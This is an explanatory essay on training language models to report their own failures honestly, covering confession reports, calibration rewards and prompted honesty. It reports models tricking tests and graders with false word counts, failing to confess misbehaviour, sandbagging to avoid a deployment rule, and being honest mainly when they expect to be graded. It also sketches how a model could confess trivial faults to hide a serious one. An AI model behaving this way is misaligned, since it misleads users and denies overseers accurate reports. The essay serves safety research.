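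A model could still try to fool the grader that scores its confession. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that honesty is usually easier. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task and a 50% chance of tricking the tests, so tricking the tests is its best strategy for the answer. Even if it could also trick the confession's grader half the time, it would do better to confess as long as the grader accepted honest confessions more often than that. A confession of cheating is easy to check because the grader knows where to look.

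OpenAI tested this by training a model with a weak grader that was bad at counting. One task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after its sentences whether or not the number was right, then confessed in its report that it had not met the requirement. During training, the model got better at fooling the grader, but its confessions also became more accurate, and it eventually admitted nearly all its failures.

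In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, a version of GPT-5 Thinking broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. The 4.4% is a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well. If it had misbehaved in 20% of cases, it would have failed to confess to 22% of its misbehaviour.

Most of the missed confessions came from genuine confusion, such as when the model didn't detect its own mistake. The method is better at revealing shortcuts than ignorance. This is a serious limit for factual questions, because a model can't confess to giving the wrong drug dose if it hasn't detected the error.

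The newer results from Barak and colleagues were mixed. After further training, the model more often named the instruction it had broken instead of saying it was unsure whether it had misbehaved. But it seemed to get worse on a test of sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). In most of these cases, it admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say it did so to avoid a rule against deploying high-scoring models. Barak and colleagues also warn that a model may answer the report's questions honestly and still leave out a problem nobody thought to ask about.

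A confession can also work like a salesman's admission of a small, harmless flaw, which makes him seem honest. Suppose the grader has a 1% chance of noticing a serious hidden fault, but a 5% chance of misunderstanding an honest explanation and marking it down. If the penalty is the same in both cases, the model scores better by confessing a few trivial faults and omitting the serious one. Giving extra credit for revealing serious faults could reverse this incentive.

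The same network writes both the answer and the confession, so training one may change the other. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this problem by training a small set of extra weights to produce honest confessions and keeping them switched off while the model writes its answer.

### Why a prompt for honesty isn't enough

A separate report is much less useful if nobody has trained the model to use it honestly. Rocchia (2026), in *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied*, gave GPT-5.6 Sol 100 invented logs in which a database query had never returned its results. Each log ended with a question that only those results could answer. When asked directly, the model recognised that data were missing in every log that passed the initial checks.

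| Instruction | Used old data without mentioning the problem | Used old data with a caveat | Said the answer wasn't available |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73 | 25 | 2 |
| "Be honest in your response." | 9 | 83 | 8 |
| Add a structured record of unresolved issues | 70 | 26 | 4 |

Asking for honesty mostly produced caveats on answers that the model shouldn't have given. The caveats were true and better than silence, but users still received an out-of-date figure, from a model that sounded more candid. The structured record disclosed nothing beyond what was in the main answers. It mentioned the missing data in 30 cases, all of which also had a warning in the main answer, and in the other 70 it contained a statement that nothing remained open.

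Rocchia tested one model in one scenario, and the figures in the last column are uncertain because a human check confirmed only 11 of 15 such labels. The model also wrote the record in the same response as the answer, whereas OpenAI's model writes its confession afterwards. The results therefore show that giving a model a place to admit problems isn't enough, but they don't show that trained confessions would fail in the same way.

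Training for honesty is less reliable if the model can tell when it is being graded. The late version of o3 kept more promises when it believed graders rewarded honesty. It showed the same pattern in another test by Højmark and colleagues, where it could succeed only by reporting falsified numbers. Barak and colleagues hope to reduce this problem by training a model to produce confessions across all its ordinary tasks, so that it doesn't learn to be honest only in situations that look like safety tests.

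### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published standards for what their models should do when unsure. OpenAI's Model Spec is more specific about when to hedge, and it ranks the possible outcomes, which Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, does not. Under the constitution, Claude should be calibrated and open about its confidence, avoid deliberate vagueness and leave out needless caveats. It should also not create false impressions through technically true statements or selective framing. An honest-sounding caveat that distracts from a larger problem would seem to break that rule, even if the caveat is true.

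OpenAI's ranking is also a way to compare the scoring methods. The table lists the outcomes from best to worst and gives the reward for each, treating a stated confidence of 90% as confident and 60% as hedged. For the Brier-based reward, "no answer" means a response that earns no point for accuracy and states 0% confidence.

| Outcome | Accuracy only | Reinforced Hesitation, penalty of 1 | Accuracy minus Brier penalty |
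|---|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 1 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Hedged and right | 1 | 1 | 0.84 |
| No answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hedged and wrong | 0 | −1 | −0.36 |
| Confident and wrong | 0 | −1 | −0.81 |

Only the Brier-based reward ranks all five outcomes in OpenAI's order. Reinforced Hesitation separates wrong answers from refusals but gives hedged and confident answers the same reward. The drawback of the Brier-based reward is that a well-calibrated model never does worse by guessing with low stated confidence than by declining to answer, because its expected reward for guessing, p², is never negative. For a question about a dangerous drug, a refusal might be safer than a guess marked "10%", because some readers will remember the guess but forget the number.

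### How accurate admissions can still mislead

A model that admits its limits accurately on one subject can lead users to trust it too much on another. The model trained by Damani and colleagues had a calibration error of 0.03 on familiar questions and 0.21 on other question sets. A user who had checked its confidence on familiar questions would rightly learn that answers given with 80% confidence are correct about 80% of the time. On a new subject, such answers might be correct only about 60% of the time, and the user couldn't tell this from the answers.

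Training that scores a model's stated confidence also doesn't score the wording around the number. A model that wrote "The answer is clearly Paris" and then stated 60% confidence would get the same reward as if it had written "It may be Paris" with the same number. If a chat interface hid the number, the user would see only the confident sentence. Liu and colleagues found that existing methods for matching confidence to accuracy could even make a model's wording less faithful to its own uncertainty. Corrections to reward models can remove a penalty on phrases such as "I'm not sure", but they don't by themselves teach a model when to use such phrases.

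A more direct remedy would be to score how confident the whole answer makes a reader. Damani and colleagues describe a related method by Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in which a model's reward depends on how much confidence a listener model assigns to its answers. A developer could apply the Brier penalty to the listener's confidence, which would account for the effect of concessions as well as hedges.

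Suppose a graceful concession raises the listener's confidence from 60% to 80%, whether the answer is right or wrong. The penalty for a right answer falls from 0.16 to 0.04, while the penalty for a wrong one rises from 0.36 to 0.64. The concession improves the expected score only if the answer has more than a 70% chance of being right. Training on this score would therefore discourage a model from adding persuasive concessions to doubtful answers. But the listener would have to react as people do, because a concession that doesn't change a listener model's confidence might still raise a person's.
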